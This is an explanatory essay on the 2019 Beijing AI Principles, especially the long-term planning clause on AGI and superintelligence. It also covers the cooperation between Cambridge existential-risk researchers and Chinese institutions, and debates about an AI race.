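# Cambridge's existential-risk researchers and Chinese institutions on AI principles: the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, the joint work and its results

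## Who took part, and why did existential-risk researchers want to work with China?

The Beijing AI Principles are 15 principles for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the group that published them in 2019. The last principle calls for research on the risks of AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. Also in 2019, two research centres at the University of Cambridge, one of which studies threats to human survival, began formal work with Zeng and other Chinese scholars. In 2020, five authors from Cambridge and Beijing published a paper arguing that countries with different cultures could cooperate on the ethics and governance of AI. The participants were academics, though some of the Chinese institutions had government backing.

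### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be a clear example. Existential-risk research on AI mainly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

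Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary a little. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans, and suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. They also explain that AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, because AI that is good at AI research can help build AI that is even better at it. They worry most that people would permanently lose control of such systems.

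AGI seemed more remote in 2019 than it does now. That January, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran one of the Cambridge centres, gave a conference talk called *AGI: Racing and cooperating*. He described AGI as a speculative prospect that might at some point come to seem imminent. Seven years later, Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has arrived.

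AI principles are short published lists of values or rules for developing and using AI, usually without legal force. Companies, professional bodies, governments and research institutes wrote many of them between 2016 and 2020. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh ran, mentioned several in a 2019 report to its management board. The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The engineers' association IEEE had spent three years on its guidance and drawn on thousands of experts. According to the report, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the centre, had surveyed a dozen sets of principles from the previous two years and thought the field should now study how principles conflict when people try to apply them.

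*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020), a joint Cambridge–Beijing paper, attributes the new attention to ethics to machine learning's simultaneous spread into translation, transport, education and science. It also treats ethical guidelines as a "softer" form of governance and a possible starting point for regulation. That helps to explain why so many appeared, since a company or institute can write a list in months, without a legislature, and the list gives it a say in whatever rules come later.

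### The institutions and the people

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) works on dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including pandemics, environmental disasters and AI. The university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) studies the future of AI in general and is not an existential-risk centre. *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), a Future of Life Institute conference handout, lists LCFI people from a range of fields, including a specialist in measuring machine and animal intelligence, an adviser on European AI policy and the leader of a project on trust and transparency.

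Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of CSER and the philosopher Stephen Cave was executive director of LCFI. The two won a prize for a joint paper. The centres also shared staff, with Ó hÉigeartaigh directing an LCFI programme on the near- and long-term effects of AI and Whittlestone working for both centres.

This overlap matters because LCFI was the formal partner in much of what followed, including the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK), which it set up with a Chinese institute in 2019. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs in Beijing, ran a workshop series from 2019 to 2022. In its notice of the third workshop, the centre (2023) named LCFI as its collaborator and personally thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Huw Price. Existential-risk researchers therefore did a good deal of their China work under the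 name of a centre with a broader and less alarming remit.

The central Chinese institution was the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), where Zeng works. The academy is the state's main body for scientific research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which released the Beijing AI Principles, is a separate and much younger organisation that opened in November 2018 with support from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. When the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance announced the 2020 paper, it listed BAAI among the institutions behind it, alongside Cambridge, ChinUK, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University. The Berggruen Institute China Center, the Beijing arm of a Los Angeles think tank, runs research and fellowship programmes. Zeng was a fellow of the institute, and people from the China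 Center attended the workshop that contributed to the 2020 paper.

Six people recur throughout:

- Yi Zeng, a professor at CASIA, studies AI modelled on the brain as well as AI ethics. He later joined the United Nations advisory body on AI and became founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*.
- Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, co-founded CSER and was LCFI's first academic director.
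- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director in 2019, was one of two lead authors of the 2020 paper.
- Jess Whittlestone, a researcher on AI ethics and policy, was the other.
- Yang Liu, a philosopher of probability and decision theory at Cambridge and LCFI, organised workshops on decision theory and AI with Price.
- Zhe Liu, a philosopher at Peking University, was the 2020 paper's second Beijing author, with Zeng.

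Zeng led the drafting of a warning about AGI, but he was also trying to work out how to build it. In 2019 he described his own research field as brain-inspired AGI.

### Why talk of a race looked dangerous

Concern about an AI race gave the Cambridge researchers a reason to want Chinese partners before they had any formal partnership. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in the field would rule the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh opened a 2019 talk with both statements. He and Cave had written a short paper in November 2017 on where such language might lead. The paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), treated talk of an AI race and an actual race as separate dangers.

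Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that some of the talk of an AI race was accurate, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world. But they argued that if a government believes a rival is racing towards a decisive lead, it has a reason to race too, and the rival can see it doing so. Once both are racing, each treats delay as a loss and has a reason to cut whatever causes it, including safety testing, regulation and public debate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh named corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict as likely results. They asked researchers to help find a different way of describing the rush to build powerful AI, one that would encourage collaboration.

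Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, drew on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh to explain how talk of an AI race makes ethical considerations seem like obstacles, and added that such talk makes dialogue between research groups less likely. Heather Roff, a Cambridge researcher, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2019) that competition across whole economies is not an arms race, and that governments which describe it in military terms may adopt policies that make real fighting more likely.

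The incentives are worse for AGI. Ordinary AI has many markets and changing leaders, and a company that comes second can still do well. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked his 2019 audience whether a race to AGI would leave room for many winners, or whether the first to arrive might hold a lead that nobody could overturn. He added on his slide that "beliefs matter". If enough people believe the winner will take everything, they will act as though it were true, even if it isn't. An AGI that escaped its makers' control would endanger people everywhere, so a centre for existential risk had as much reason to care about safety standards in Beijing as in San Francisco.

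When CSER announced the 2020 paper, it explained why its concern about AI risk extended to China. Without cooperation, it said, competition between countries could deprive safety work of resources and raise the global risk from AI, and narratives about an AI race put that cooperation in doubt. In the paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues added that mistrust might become harder to overcome as AI grew more capable, so relationships would be easier to build early, before anyone urgently needed them.

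Changing how people talk about the race will not do much if it comes mainly from military and commercial interests. Hagendorff, who strongly disliked the race, thought it was already long established in practice. Some people also accept the danger and still want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument that sufficiently powerful AI would let whoever controls it overpower everyone else, so a country should make sure it gets there first. They reply that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but no opponent is certain to, and what one country does affects what the other decides. They propose both deterrence and cooperation as ways to influence that decision. This is a better argument for engagement than the one about rhetoric alone, because it holds even if the competition is real. But it requires contact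 or pressure that reaches decision-makers, and academic workshops may not reach them.

Later events have not settled the matter. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which fits the view that the race narrative was exaggerated. The narrative spread anyway, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied where the narrative came from. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on that work, describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If that is right, much of the race talk came from companies that stood to gain from it, not from a misunderstanding of China that academic exchange could correct.

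### Brian Tse's case for cooperation

The race argument was a reason to talk to China, and Brian Tse had more practical answers about whom to talk to and what to discuss. He was a policy affiliate at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, had worked at a Chinese AI hardware company, and had written the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter. In the charter, OpenAI warned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. Tse used that warning as the starting point for a talk in January 2019 at Beneficial AGI, a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico.

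In *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI*, Tse (2019) based his case on three premises, that AGI was a serious possibility within decades, that it carried significant risks, and that cooperation could benefit both sides. He tried to show that prominent people in China already accepted each of them. Huang Tiejun, who chaired Peking University's computer science department, had guessed that AGI might be 15 to 30 years away. The machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua had told serious colleagues not to touch "strong AI", because its arrival could bring humanity's greatest crisis of survival. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had written of an irreversible end to humanity. Tse also quoted Zeng on teaching students to prevent "existential and potential risks". The quotations show that some respected people in China were worried before the Beijing AI Principles came out, but Tse picked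 them to persuade a Western audience, so they cannot show how common such views were.

He proposed four approaches:

1. Joint technical research on AI safety. Tse pointed to existing research partnerships, such as MIT's with the Chinese company SenseTime, and to a Chinese white paper of 2018 that called for international work on robustness and hidden safety risks.
2. Membership of international alliances. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had recently joined the Partnership on AI, a body in which companies and civil society groups discuss good practice.
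3. A transnational epistemic community, meaning a network of experts from several countries whose shared understanding of a problem can shape policy. Researchers in different countries were already writing many of the leading AI papers together.
4. Bridges between ethical principles. Several Chinese lists gave safety a prominent place, and Tencent's approach included a precaution that any future AGI should serve humanity's interests.

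Cambridge and its partners later worked mostly on the expert network and the comparison of principles, and did much less joint technical research.

Tse acknowledged that the difference between "AI safety" and "AI security" posed a difficulty. Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both. His slides translate it as "safe" when quoting Baidu's founder and as "secure" when quoting an official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A Chinese speaker who promises *anquan* AI may therefore mean a system that does not harm people by accident, one that enemies cannot attack, or one that does not threaten the state. Two delegations could endorse the same sentence but understand it as committing them to different things.

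Some of the future partners could also have met at the conference, where Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a keynote. Nine people on the Future of Life Institute's list of participants came from organisations in China or Hong Kong: Zeng; Huang; Hang Su of Tsinghua University; three researchers from Tencent's research institute; Bing Song, who directed the Berggruen Institute China Center; Neil Zhu of University AI, a training company; and De Kai of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang Liu was also on the list, but Price, Whittlestone and Zhe Liu were not. The list places Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh at the same event a few months before the Beijing AI Principles appeared, but it doesn't show whether they talked.

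Later in 2019 Tse made the case again to an audience of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. This time he grouped the dangers into accidents, misuse and racing. His example of racing was the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. He said the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency system because its false alarms would make them look bad beside their competitors. He told the moderator that China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capability and that its companies focused more on products than on long-term research. He based his case on what both sides might gain or lose in five to twenty years. He set aside industrial espionage, the merging of civilian and military research, and civil liberties, saying that each needed its own discussion.

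## What does the long-term planning clause say, and whom did it bind?

In May 2019, four months after the Puerto Rico conference, Yi Zeng and his colleagues published their 15 principles. The last, on long-term planning, covers AGI and superintelligence in two sentences. People who worry about AI risk have since quoted it as a sign that Chinese institutions share their worry. Whether they are right depends on the clause's wording and on who signed it.

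### Drafters and signatories

According to the official English text, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng was the lead drafter and BAAI led the release on 25 May 2019. (Some accounts give 28 May, but Xinhua, the state news agency, had already reported the release on the 26th.) Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and an industry alliance endorsed the principles the same day. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), a profile of BAAI from Stanford University's DigiChina project, explains that BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety, which Zeng ran, released the principles.

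BAAI consulted other organisations during the drafting. Danit Gal, an associate fellow at LCFI, described a "multi-stakeholder consultative process" in an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, describes universities and companies deliberating under BAAI's leadership. Neither account records who proposed the clause on AGI or whether anyone objected to it.

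Some reports gave Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent a larger role than the official text supports. That text lists no individual company, only the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance, though the list ends in "etc." and may be incomplete. China Daily's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), a Xinhua report, mentions "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, and Digital Watch, in *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles*, reported that the three companies had themselves endorsed the principles. Packt Hub, a programming publisher's news site, called them co-developers. The official text and the Xinhua report are closest to the event, and they support only the claim that an alliance including the companies signed, which commits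 a company to less than its own signature would.

### The fifteen principles

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

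Much of this, including the passages on privacy, fairness, transparency and consent, would fit in any list from the period. The drafters also wanted AI to benefit both people and nature, an aim stated in the preamble, in Do Good and in the long-term planning clause. In the preamble they linked AI to "a community of common destiny", a slogan of Xi Jinping's foreign policy. Brian Tse had used another translation, "community of shared future", in the title of his January talk. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese technology, drew attention to the phrase on Twitter within days of the principles' release, in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. She found some elements of the principles laudable and others "rather bizarre".

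### The wording of the clause

The long-term planning clause encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of Augmented Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. It also asks people to consider "strategic designs" so that AI will "always be beneficial to society and nature". The Principles define none of these terms.

Augmented Intelligence seems out of place beside superintelligence in a list of dangers, because in English the phrase usually means AI that helps people do their work. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), a later text on the same website, suggests a broader meaning. It mentions augmented intelligence, together with brain science and digital technology, in a forecast of intelligent life that could match or exceed evolved humans. "Traditional human beings" would then probably lose their place at the top. If Zeng's group already used the term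 that way in 2019, the clause covers people with technologically enhanced minds as well as machines.

The meaning of "strategic designs" is less clear. It could refer to ways of building AI, national plans, or institutions to oversee the technology. The ambiguity matters because the second sentence is the only part of the clause that goes beyond research. Its goal, that AI always be beneficial, is extremely demanding, but it requires only that some designs be considered. The drafters wrote more firmly under Be Responsible, where researchers and developers should "take concrete actions" to reduce the risks of their products. Unlike the long-term planning clause, that principle identifies who should act and gives them a duty to do so.

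The Chinese original does not appear to be any stronger than the English. The blogger greentfrapp, in *Beijing's AI Principles*, worked from the Chinese and found no significant difference apart from some mistranslations. But the blogger's notes cover the long-term planning clause by title only, so they are weak evidence about its exact force. The official English is rough in places. Under For Humanity, people should not use AI "to against, utilize or harm human beings", where Xinhua has "counter, use, or harm people". Xinhua also wrote "shall" for the official "should" in several places, for example on caution about AI that may affect employment. Chinese often uses a single verb, *ying*, for both, so the firmer tone probably comes from the translator. "Shall" would make little difference to this clause anyway, because somebody would still have to encourage the research.

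The clause makes nobody responsible for the research and provides no budget or institute for it. The drafters set no threshold, such as a level of ability at which developers would have to run certain tests or stop, and they put no limit on building AGI or superintelligence. They don't mention human extinction or a permanent loss of control either. "Potential risks" could include those things, but it could also mean unemployment or fraud. An institute could do everything the clause recommends while spending nearly all its money on building AGI and a little on studying the dangers. Zeng could therefore follow the clause and continue his own work on brain-inspired AGI.

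### The principles around it

The principle closest to technical safety work is Control Risks, in the research and development group. It recommends continuous efforts to make AI systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, and it covers the safety of the system, its data and its surroundings. The English text uses both "safety" and "security", which the Chinese word *anquan* does not distinguish. The principle applies to AI in general, so AGI developers should presumably follow it too. But a developer who tries and fails to make a system controllable has still made the recommended effort, and Control Risks does not cover what to do next.

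The Harmony and Cooperation principle comes closer to what worried the Cambridge researchers. It calls for AI governance across disciplines, organisations and regions, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already warned about racing, but in their account mutual fear is enough to cause a race, even if nobody is malicious. A government could therefore sincerely endorse the principle and keep racing because it saw its own motives as defensive. The principle is also not linked to AGI, where a race would be most dangerous.

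The same principle contains the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis". According to Gal, Zeng said the phrase comes from the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which living things evolve together instead of competing, and that it applies especially to people and machines. This background differs from that of most Western writing on superintelligence, which has mostly been about how people can keep control. Zeng also had in mind a future in which people and very capable machines live side by side, and the long-term planning clause is compatible with both aims.

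The Adaptation and Moderation principle may weaken the clause. Under it, governance measures should match AI's "development status" so that they do not hinder proper use. Nobody had built AGI in 2019, so a strict reader could conclude that it was too early for rules and that research was enough. That reading fits the long-term planning clause well, but it conflicts with the usual argument of existential-risk researchers that precautions should be in place before a dangerous system exists.

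Under Open and Share, the drafters encourage open AI platforms to prevent monopolies and spread the benefits. This is reasonable for most software, but a developer who publishes a dangerous system cannot take it back. The principles are not ranked, so a developer who thinks openness and control conflict has to decide alone which matters more. Jess Whittlestone had this sort of problem in mind when she argued that the field should study conflicts between principles.

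### Legal status

The principles had no legal force. The drafters called them "an initiative", and there was no penalty for ignoring them and no body to check compliance. TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's cabinet, had neither written nor endorsed them. It also guessed that the science ministry, one of BAAI's backers, had very likely approved the text for publication. Even if it had, that approval would not have made the principles policy. MERICS considered a set of national principles from June 2019 to be the most official Chinese statement on AI ethics. In DigiChina's translation (2019), those principles also recommend research on future risks, but from "increasingly advanced AI".

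The clause therefore bound nobody in law. The universities and institutes that signed had publicly committed to the principles, and they risked some embarrassment if they acted against them. For this clause that risk was small, because it is hard to show that a signatory has failed to encourage research.

In May 2019 there was also a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline, backed by China's industry ministry, which included ethical reviews and the gradual creation of supervision mechanisms for the industry. Gal thought this would add a significantly stronger degree of enforcement if the pledge came into effect. The Beijing AI Principles contain nothing comparable. Under Subdivision and Implementation, the drafters ask others to write more detailed guidelines and promote their use.

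MERICS found little sign that voluntary commitments had changed what Chinese AI companies did by 2021, though such commitments sometimes do change organisations' behaviour. Few of the companies had turned their principles into procedures. The facial-recognition company Megvii, one of BAAI's backers, was an exception because it had an ethics committee, but one foreigner listed as a member said he had never joined. In January 2020, DigiChina was more hopeful about the Beijing AI Principles. It called them "still vague" but thought that BAAI, with its ties to government, universities and industry, could work out with companies how to apply them, and that they might guide later regulation.

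### Reception in 2019

Foreign commentators mostly wanted to know whether the principles meant that China would use AI differently. MIT Technology Review, in a report that EISMD reposted, suggested that Beijing might be signaling a willingness to rethink its use of the technology, and found the principles remarkably similar to Western frameworks. Zeng told Xinhua that they showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". BAAI published an official English translation, which greentfrapp took as a sign that it was writing for foreigners. greentfrapp also thought that the short, informal presentation might mean that not much work had gone into the principles.

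TechNode gave the most detailed assessment, comparing the Beijing principles with those that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had released on 22 May. The OECD had five principles and five recommendations to governments, each a single sentence, and TechNode found them bland. It thought the Beijing text had more substance because it dealt separately with research, use and governance and acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence. But the text still lacked concrete steps for implementation, and TechNode considered a 2018 speech by Jason Si of Tencent the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles from China. Governments had adopted the OECD's principles, which gave them a standing that BAAI's could not gain through extra detail.

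Gal and MERICS both called the Beijing AI Principles action-oriented, which seems to contradict TechNode, but they disagree mostly about what to compare the principles with. The principles give separate advice to developers and users, which is fairly practical compared with the OECD's ten sentences. They offer very little help to someone deciding whether to train a particular AI system, and the long-term planning clause offers the least.

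The harshest criticism concerned surveillance. TechNode thought the principles were probably written in good faith, but found them hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was using AI to monitor its citizens and profile ethnic minorities. It cited a 2018 paper, with Chinese public funding, on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. Şerife Wong, in another tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, contrasted the passages on privacy, dignity and consent with the treatment of people in Xinjiang and asked, "So it's just for AGI?" The joke had a point, because respecting privacy would have required the state and its suppliers to give something up immediately, whereas a promise about superintelligence required nothing of them in 2019.

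### The clause as evidence of Chinese concern

In an online discussion of existential risk, one participant said they knew of no major group in China that professed to care about such risks from AI. Another replied by quoting the long-term planning clause and Harmony and Cooperation, adding that they had only stumbled on the document. The Asilomar AI Principles and the OpenAI Charter had both dealt with very advanced AI before 2019, so Gal overstated the case by calling the document's long-term outlook unique among global principles.

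The reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Chinese institutions would not discuss the risks of AGI in public. A state-backed institute published the clause, and two of the country's leading universities endorsed it. Nobody obliged them to bring up superintelligence, and foreign critics would not have noticed if they had left it out. But the participant had asked about existential risk, and the clause doesn't mention it. The signatories also endorsed all 15 principles at once, so a university that cared about fairness or employment could easily sign without having an opinion about superintelligence.

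The case is much stronger for Zeng than for the institutions. Tse reported before the principles came out that Zeng had told students they should work to prevent existential risks. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts his interview with a People's Daily commentator under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In it, he explains why safety should be the top priority with superintelligence. The interview followed an open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing it. The clause he drafted in 2019 had asked for research and did not suggest that anyone slow down.

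## Where did the clause come from?

The closest known source for the wording of the long-term planning clause is a paper that Zeng and two CASIA colleagues posted in December 2018, the month before the Puerto Rico conference. By 2019 researchers in Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and elsewhere had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for years, and Zeng had met some of them, but no closer wording is known from their work.

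### The 2018 comparison of AI principles

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets of principles. Thirteen came from academic, non-profit and similar bodies, ten from companies, and four from governments and their advisers. Only one of the 27, the Harmonious AI Principles, was Chinese. China's science ministry funded the study through a project on the social ethics of AI.

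The researchers chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability and "AGI/ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. They picked keywords for each topic by hand. For AGI/ASI these were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

Different authors use different words for the same idea, so the researchers extended their keyword lists with word2vec. This method turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on which other words tend to appear near it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

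cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts. For each keyword, the researchers ranked other words by similarity and kept only those above the first word that clearly meant something else. For "fairness", for example, they kept "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

A document's coverage was the share of the ten topics that it mentioned at least once. The principles of SAP, a German software company, dealt at length with collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but seemed to omit sharing, accountability and AGI/ASI, so their coverage was 70%. The Harmonious AI Principles covered 80%, although they went into little detail. SAP's principles would also have reached 80% if the company had added a sentence saying that it had no plans to build superintelligence.

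Coverage is therefore a poor guide to how seriously an organisation takes a topic, and Zeng and colleagues warned that a gap might only reflect a different emphasis. The search could also miss relevant passages. Of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, only the last contains any of the hand-picked keywords for AGI/ASI. The two before it contain none, although they cover existential risks and AI that improves itself. Other lists may have dealt with very advanced AI in words the search did not pick up.

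With that caution, Zeng and colleagues found that most of the documents did not consider AGI or superintelligence. They recommended "long-term strategic design for AGI and ASI" because long-term planning could provide "arrangements for potential risks in advance". Five months later, the last of the Beijing AI Principles was titled "Long-term Planning" and called for research on "potential risks" and consideration of "strategic designs". Zeng was the lead author of both texts, so the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

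The paper also helps explain the phrase "strategic designs", which is unclear in the clause. Zeng and colleagues used "design" mostly for the thinking that goes into a set of principles, and they addressed their advice to people who would write more of them, so the phrase probably means planning ahead, not a method of building machines. If so, the recommendation was weaker in the Beijing text. In December Zeng wanted arrangements for the risks made in advance, but in May he and his fellow drafters asked for research, with designs to be "considered". BAAI's consultation may have softened the recommendation, or Zeng may have thought that a public declaration needed gentler language.

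The comparison suggests that part of the clause's purpose may have been completeness, which would also explain why it is so short. Zeng and colleagues had argued that nobody should simply adopt one of the existing lists, because each had gaps and a full framework would need to combine them. The Beijing AI Principles mention all ten topics, so they score 100% on Zeng and colleagues' own measure. Most of those topics would come up in any long list, but most other authors had left out AGI/ASI. Zeng had criticised them for this, so it would have been inconsistent for him to leave it out himself.

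### What Zeng could have taken from Asilomar and OpenAI

The comparison included two well-known documents that, unlike most, discussed AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles under the heading "Longer-term Issues". The OpenAI Charter (2018) defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The table lists both alongside the two texts that Zeng led.

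| Text | AI concerned | What the authors wanted | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Advanced AI, self-improving AI and superintelligence | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected harm; strict control of self-improving systems | Not specified |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | AGI | Safety research; an end to competition if a careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI |
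| Zeng and colleagues, December 2018 | AGI and superintelligence | Long-term planning, with arrangements for risks in advance | Researchers and authors of future principles |
| Long-term planning clause, May 2019 | Augmented Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence | Continuous research; consideration of strategic designs | Not specified |

OpenAI made the most specific promise. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI had wide discretion over which rivals counted as safety-conscious, but an outsider could at least ask whether the company had kept its promise.

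The Asilomar AI Principles are closer to the Beijing clause. They also combine planning, risk and superintelligence under a heading about the long term, and the phrase "beneficial AI", which appears in the Beijing preamble, was the Future of Life Institute's slogan. But some of the strongest Asilomar language has no equivalent in the Beijing text. The Asilomar AI Principles name existential risks and say that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The Beijing AI Principles say, under Do Good, that AI should benefit all mankind, but do not contrast this with benefiting a single state. A government-backed institute might have found that contrast awkward, though there is no record of anyone objecting to it.

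Zeng's group had certainly read the Asilomar principles closely. In a passage on ambiguous words, Zeng and colleagues noted that "self-improvement" in the Asilomar principles is something to be very cautious about in an advanced AI system, whereas the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asked it of its own members. They also noted that "race" refers to competition in the Asilomar principles but to ethnicity in a trade union's list. The Beijing principle against a "malicious AI race" could also owe something to their reading of Asilomar.

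Other people consulted on the Beijing principles could have read the two documents in Chinese. The Future of Life Institute offered a Chinese translation of the *Asilomar AI Principles*, and a computer science website at Shanghai Jiao Tong University carries them in both English and Chinese. There was also Tse's Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter.

Few documents took advanced AI seriously, so the common source matters. IBM, which was also in the comparison, had written that its "cognitive systems" would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. The IEEE did have a committee on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, but according to the Future of Life Institute, its co-chair was Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on AI risk. Where Western principles covered AGI, people from the small field of AI-risk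 research were often involved. They had helped make AGI a subject that such principles might be expected to cover, and Zeng used it as one of his ten topics.

This is the best case for Western influence, and it mostly concerns the Future of Life Institute. Cambridge is connected indirectly, through Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who co-founded both the institute and CSER. Zeng's reading shows how the idea could have reached him, but he was already working on AGI and might have included the topic anyway. He could also have found a precedent in China by then, since Tencent had included AGI and superintelligence in its principles.

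### Harmonious AI and Zeng's own interest

The Harmonious AI Principles show that Zeng had a different picture of advanced AI from the one at Asilomar. Zeng and colleagues included the principles in their 2018 comparison but listed the author as the "HAIP Initiative", with a web address at Zeng's research centre, and did not mention that he was behind them. His biography in the Puerto Rico conference handout lists them among his recent work. Zeng was therefore scoring his own list along with the others, though he did not especially favour it. It tied for seventh place on topics and came 16th on keywords.

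Its safety principle, as Tse quoted it, requires "concrete design" to avoid known and potential safety issues. It applies to AI in general and has no separate rule for AGI. Unusually, it states that AI systems should be safe for other AI and for themselves as well as for people, whereas Western writers on superintelligence mostly wanted to protect people from it. Zeng and colleagues went further than this in their recommendations. They thought existing principles were too human-centred, and wanted future ones to treat both people and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

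In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a talk from November 2020, Zeng traced this idea to Confucian harmony. He listed "Beneficial AI/AGI", from the Future of Life Institute and MIT, and MIRI's "Friendly AI" as separate schools of thought. He put the Beijing AI Principles under a different heading, "AI for Sustainable Development", and listed harmonious AI separately from all of these. Zeng knew the Western work by then and did not present the Beijing text as part of it. However, he was speaking eighteen months after its release, and in a talk about the world's different traditions he had a reason to stress what was distinctive about China's.

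One slide from that talk is harder to dismiss. It showed two routes to what Zeng called "super intelligent conscious living becomings", with people becoming more like machines on one and machines becoming more like people on the other. Below the phrase he listed AGI, superintelligence and augmented intelligence, the same three terms as in the clause. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, he and his co-authors later developed this into a classification. They placed people enhanced by augmented intelligence in a family of minds that began with humans, and AGI and superintelligence in one inspired by human intelligence. They also wrote that AGI and superintelligence, unlike today's machines, have life.

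Neither the Asilomar principles nor the OpenAI Charter mentions augmented intelligence as a risk. The odd place of augmented intelligence in the clause is much easier to explain if Zeng was working from his own scheme than if he was copying a Western list. The same is true of the aim that AI should benefit nature as well as society.

The evidence that Zeng was thinking about existential risk specifically is weaker. Tse quoted him as referring to "existential and potential risks", but "existing and potential risks" would be more natural in English, especially from someone whose safety principle mentions "known and potential" problems. If "existential" was a translation error, the best early evidence that Zeng used the term disappears, although he could still have worried about such outcomes.

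Other people in China besides Zeng were also discussing AGI. Tse's slides list building AGI as one of three strategic directions for Tencent's AI laboratory. Tse also cited a survey of AI experts in which the median Chinese estimate was that AI would exceed human performance in 28 years. Tan Tieniu, a senior official at Zeng's academy, called progress from narrow to general AI an "inevitable trend". In 2018 he also lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI's development and social impact, and DigiChina published a translation of the lecture as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Most of this was enthusiasm for building AGI, but people who expect a technology within a few decades have some reason to ask what could go wrong with it.

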